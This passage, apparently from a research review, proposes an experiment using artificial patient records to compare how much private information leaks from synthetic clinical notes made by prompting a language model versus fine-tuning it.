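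The task probably also matters. Sorting reviews requires no copying, so a capable model can do it without relying much on any one example. A model imitating a table or a clinical note does better when it attends closely to the examples, and a stronger model may copy their details more accurately. If the model is told to replace anything distinctive, the same ability helps it find and remove those details. This would explain most of the results, but nobody has tested it by giving small and large models from one family all three tasks.

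### A test that would settle the ranking

None of these studies compares the two methods on the same records, with the same model, at the same usefulness and against the same attacker. A test that did so could use artificial patients, so that no model has seen them before. Each patient would have a name, a job, a town and a private fact such as a rare medicine, and some of the names would be common and others rare. The researchers would set aside half of the patients at random as a baseline and run the test on the rest:

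1. Draw 100 records and put them in prompts, ten at a time. Fine-tune the same model on the same 100 records, once with LoRA and once in full.
2. Repeat this with 1,000 and 10,000 records, because few organisations would fine-tune on only 100, and with a larger model from the same family.
3. Generate 10,000 notes by each method, and count the leaks after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 notes.
4. Train a classifier on each set of notes and test it on the patients set aside. Adjust the training and the prompts until the classifiers score equally well, or report leakage at several levels of usefulness.
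5. Run everything without safeguards, then with the same safeguards for both methods, such as blocking names or replacing distinctive details first.
6. Attack the published notes alone, then the live systems. The attack by Ilić and colleagues should suit both methods, since a prompted model can be compared with the same model without its private examples.

For each patient, the researchers would record whether the name appeared, whether it appeared with the private fact in any wording, and whether the attacker could tell that the record had been used. They would then subtract the corresponding rates for the patients who were set aside. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring memorisation and extraction on the same examples. Because averages can hide leaks from a few records, the researchers should also report the number of people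 exposed and the risk to those with rare names or facts.

One draw of 100 patients would be too few, because a single leak would change the rate by one percentage point. Fifty draws would cover 5,000 patients, and a leak rate of 1% would have a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, or somewhat more because patients in the same draw share a model. The computing time looks manageable for small models. Ilić and colleagues needed less than an hour on one data-centre graphics card to fine-tune and attack each of their models, although generating the notes would take longer.

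If one method leaked less, both per patient and in total, at every number of records and every volume of output, that method would be safer for that kind of record. But which method leaks less may well depend on those two quantities, since fine-tuned models tend to leak more when they are trained on few records, and every reuse of a prompt gives its examples another chance to leak. If so, the test would show a clinic at how many records and how many synthetic notes the other method becomes safer.
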